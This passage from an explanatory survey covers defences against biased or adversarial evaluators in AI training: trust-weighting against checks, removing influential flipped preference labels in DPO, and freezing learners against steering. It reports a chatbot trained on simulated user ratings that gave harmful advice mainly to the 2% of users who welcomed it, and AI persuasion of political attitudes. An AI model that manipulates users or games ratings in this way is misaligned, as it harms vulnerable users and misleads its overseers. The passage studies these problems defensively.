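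A clever adversary wouldn't lie all the time. When the adversarial evaluator reversed only some of its answers, the method ignored it or trusted it slightly. An evaluator who lied only about politeness would be worse still. The method has just one trust value per person, so her honest answers on other topics would earn her a high value, and her lies about politeness would count in full.

#### Checking the evaluators

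Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption of an honest majority. Their method, Epistemic Source Alignment, occasionally compares the evaluators' reports with a trusted check, such as a known safety rule, and updates each evaluator's weight:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × |report − check|)

After each update it rescales the weights to add up to 1. If honest evaluators are closer to the checks by an average margin of γ, the total weight of biased evaluators after t checks is at most

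(number biased / number honest) × e^(−ηγt)

With eight biased evaluators, two honest ones, η at 0.5 and γ at 1, this is under 3% after ten checks.

In one test, an agent had to cross a grid with lava, whose true value was −50. Eighty percent of the evaluators praised a worthless "candy" square and rated lava at only −1. Agents that followed the mean or median rating headed for the candy. The agent with checks detected the false lava ratings, stopped using those evaluators' ratings and found the goal. In other tests, the method coped with evaluators who adapted their lies to regain influence. It failed when all the evaluators were biased, because it had no reliable ratings to learn from.

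The grid makes the problem easier than it might be in practice. The evaluators gained from lying about candy, but the agent could detect them because they also lied about lava. If they had told the truth about lava, which the agent could check, they would have kept their weight and could have continued recommending candy. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that an adversary has to limit its bias to twice the average error of the checks to keep its influence. But the proof assumes that the checks estimate the full true reward without bias, which a safety rule about lava doesn't do. Ghasemi and Crowley name the reliance on fixed, hand-written checks as the main limitation.

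#### Removing the most dangerous comparisons

When a developer has a finished dataset but doesn't know who supplied each label, they can use the defence by Yang and colleagues for direct preference optimisation. It calculates how far reversing each comparison could shift training, then removes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer the label favours, and the defence doesn't try to find the false labels. A softer version keeps the K comparisons but gives them less weight.

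The researchers tested both on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels reversed, which they call a stress test. They measured how far each trained policy ended up from one trained on honest data. When the attacker had reversed the most influential comparisons, removal cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. The benefit was much smaller against an attacker with a specific target policy. There, adding removal to a penalty for moving far from the starting policy cut the distance from 0.130 to 0.118.

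The developer has to guess K, the number of reversals. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence throws away good data. When the attack is small, losing that data can do more damage than the attack would have. The guarantees also cover only the simple log-linear policies described earlier, although there have been preliminary tests with small neural networks.

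### Freezing the learner

A learner that stops updating can't be steered through its updates. If firm 2 fixes its quantity at 4, firm 1's best response is to sell 4 too, and both earn 16. In this case, freezing works as well as the most stubborn retaliation, and it requires no knowledge of the rival.

The loss from freezing depends on what changes afterwards. If demand grows so that the price becomes 18 minus total output, firm 1 raises its output to 7 and the frozen firm earns 28, whereas a firm that could still learn would end up earning 36.

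It also matters when a learner freezes and which strategy it freezes at. If firm 2 freezes only after a rival has steered it down to 3, the rival can cut its output to 4.5 and earn 20.25, more than it made by steering. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player frozen as a constant defector is safe but can never earn 3, a constant cooperator is helpless, and a tit-for-tat player does well with most partners.

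An opponent can also exploit a fixed policy without changing it, as SHAPER did when its target stopped learning. A language model with fixed parameters still adapts within a conversation. If developers later train on those conversations, they only postpone the steering, though they can inspect the data first.

### Which protections help people?

People can't freeze their preferences or compute their swap regret, but some of these protections have everyday counterparts. In Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game, an investor could have kept investing only as long as the last repayment left her with a profit. The trustee could then have cheated her for just one round before having to win her back. This rule resembles tit-for-tat, but nobody has tested whether it would have protected the participants.

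Waiting before acting on a persuasive conversation may reduce its influence. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI systems' effect on political attitudes had faded by the follow-up months later. But the study doesn't show how quickly the effect fades, so waiting only a few days might achieve little.

Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food is a human version of judging plans by the current reward. It has the same drawback of binding her even if she later has good reasons to change her mind. It also works only if the assistant obeys the earlier instruction, and a company that profits from her later requests may not want the assistant to do so.

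An individual has little power to retaliate. A user can leave a service that manipulates her, but one departure hardly affects how the company trains its model. Retaliation is stronger in a duopoly, because any change in one firm's output affects its only rival.

Methods for handling unreliable evaluators could protect users indirectly by changing what a system learns from their ratings. But a reliable majority isn't enough. When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users' ratings, it gave harmful advice mainly to the 2% who welcomed it, so the other 98% had few such conversations to mark down. Independent checks could catch this if they covered conversations with susceptible users. However, someone has to decide what counts as harm, and the filter in that experiment missed borderline cases. The developer would also have to pay for the checks and accept lower ratings from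 the users being protected.
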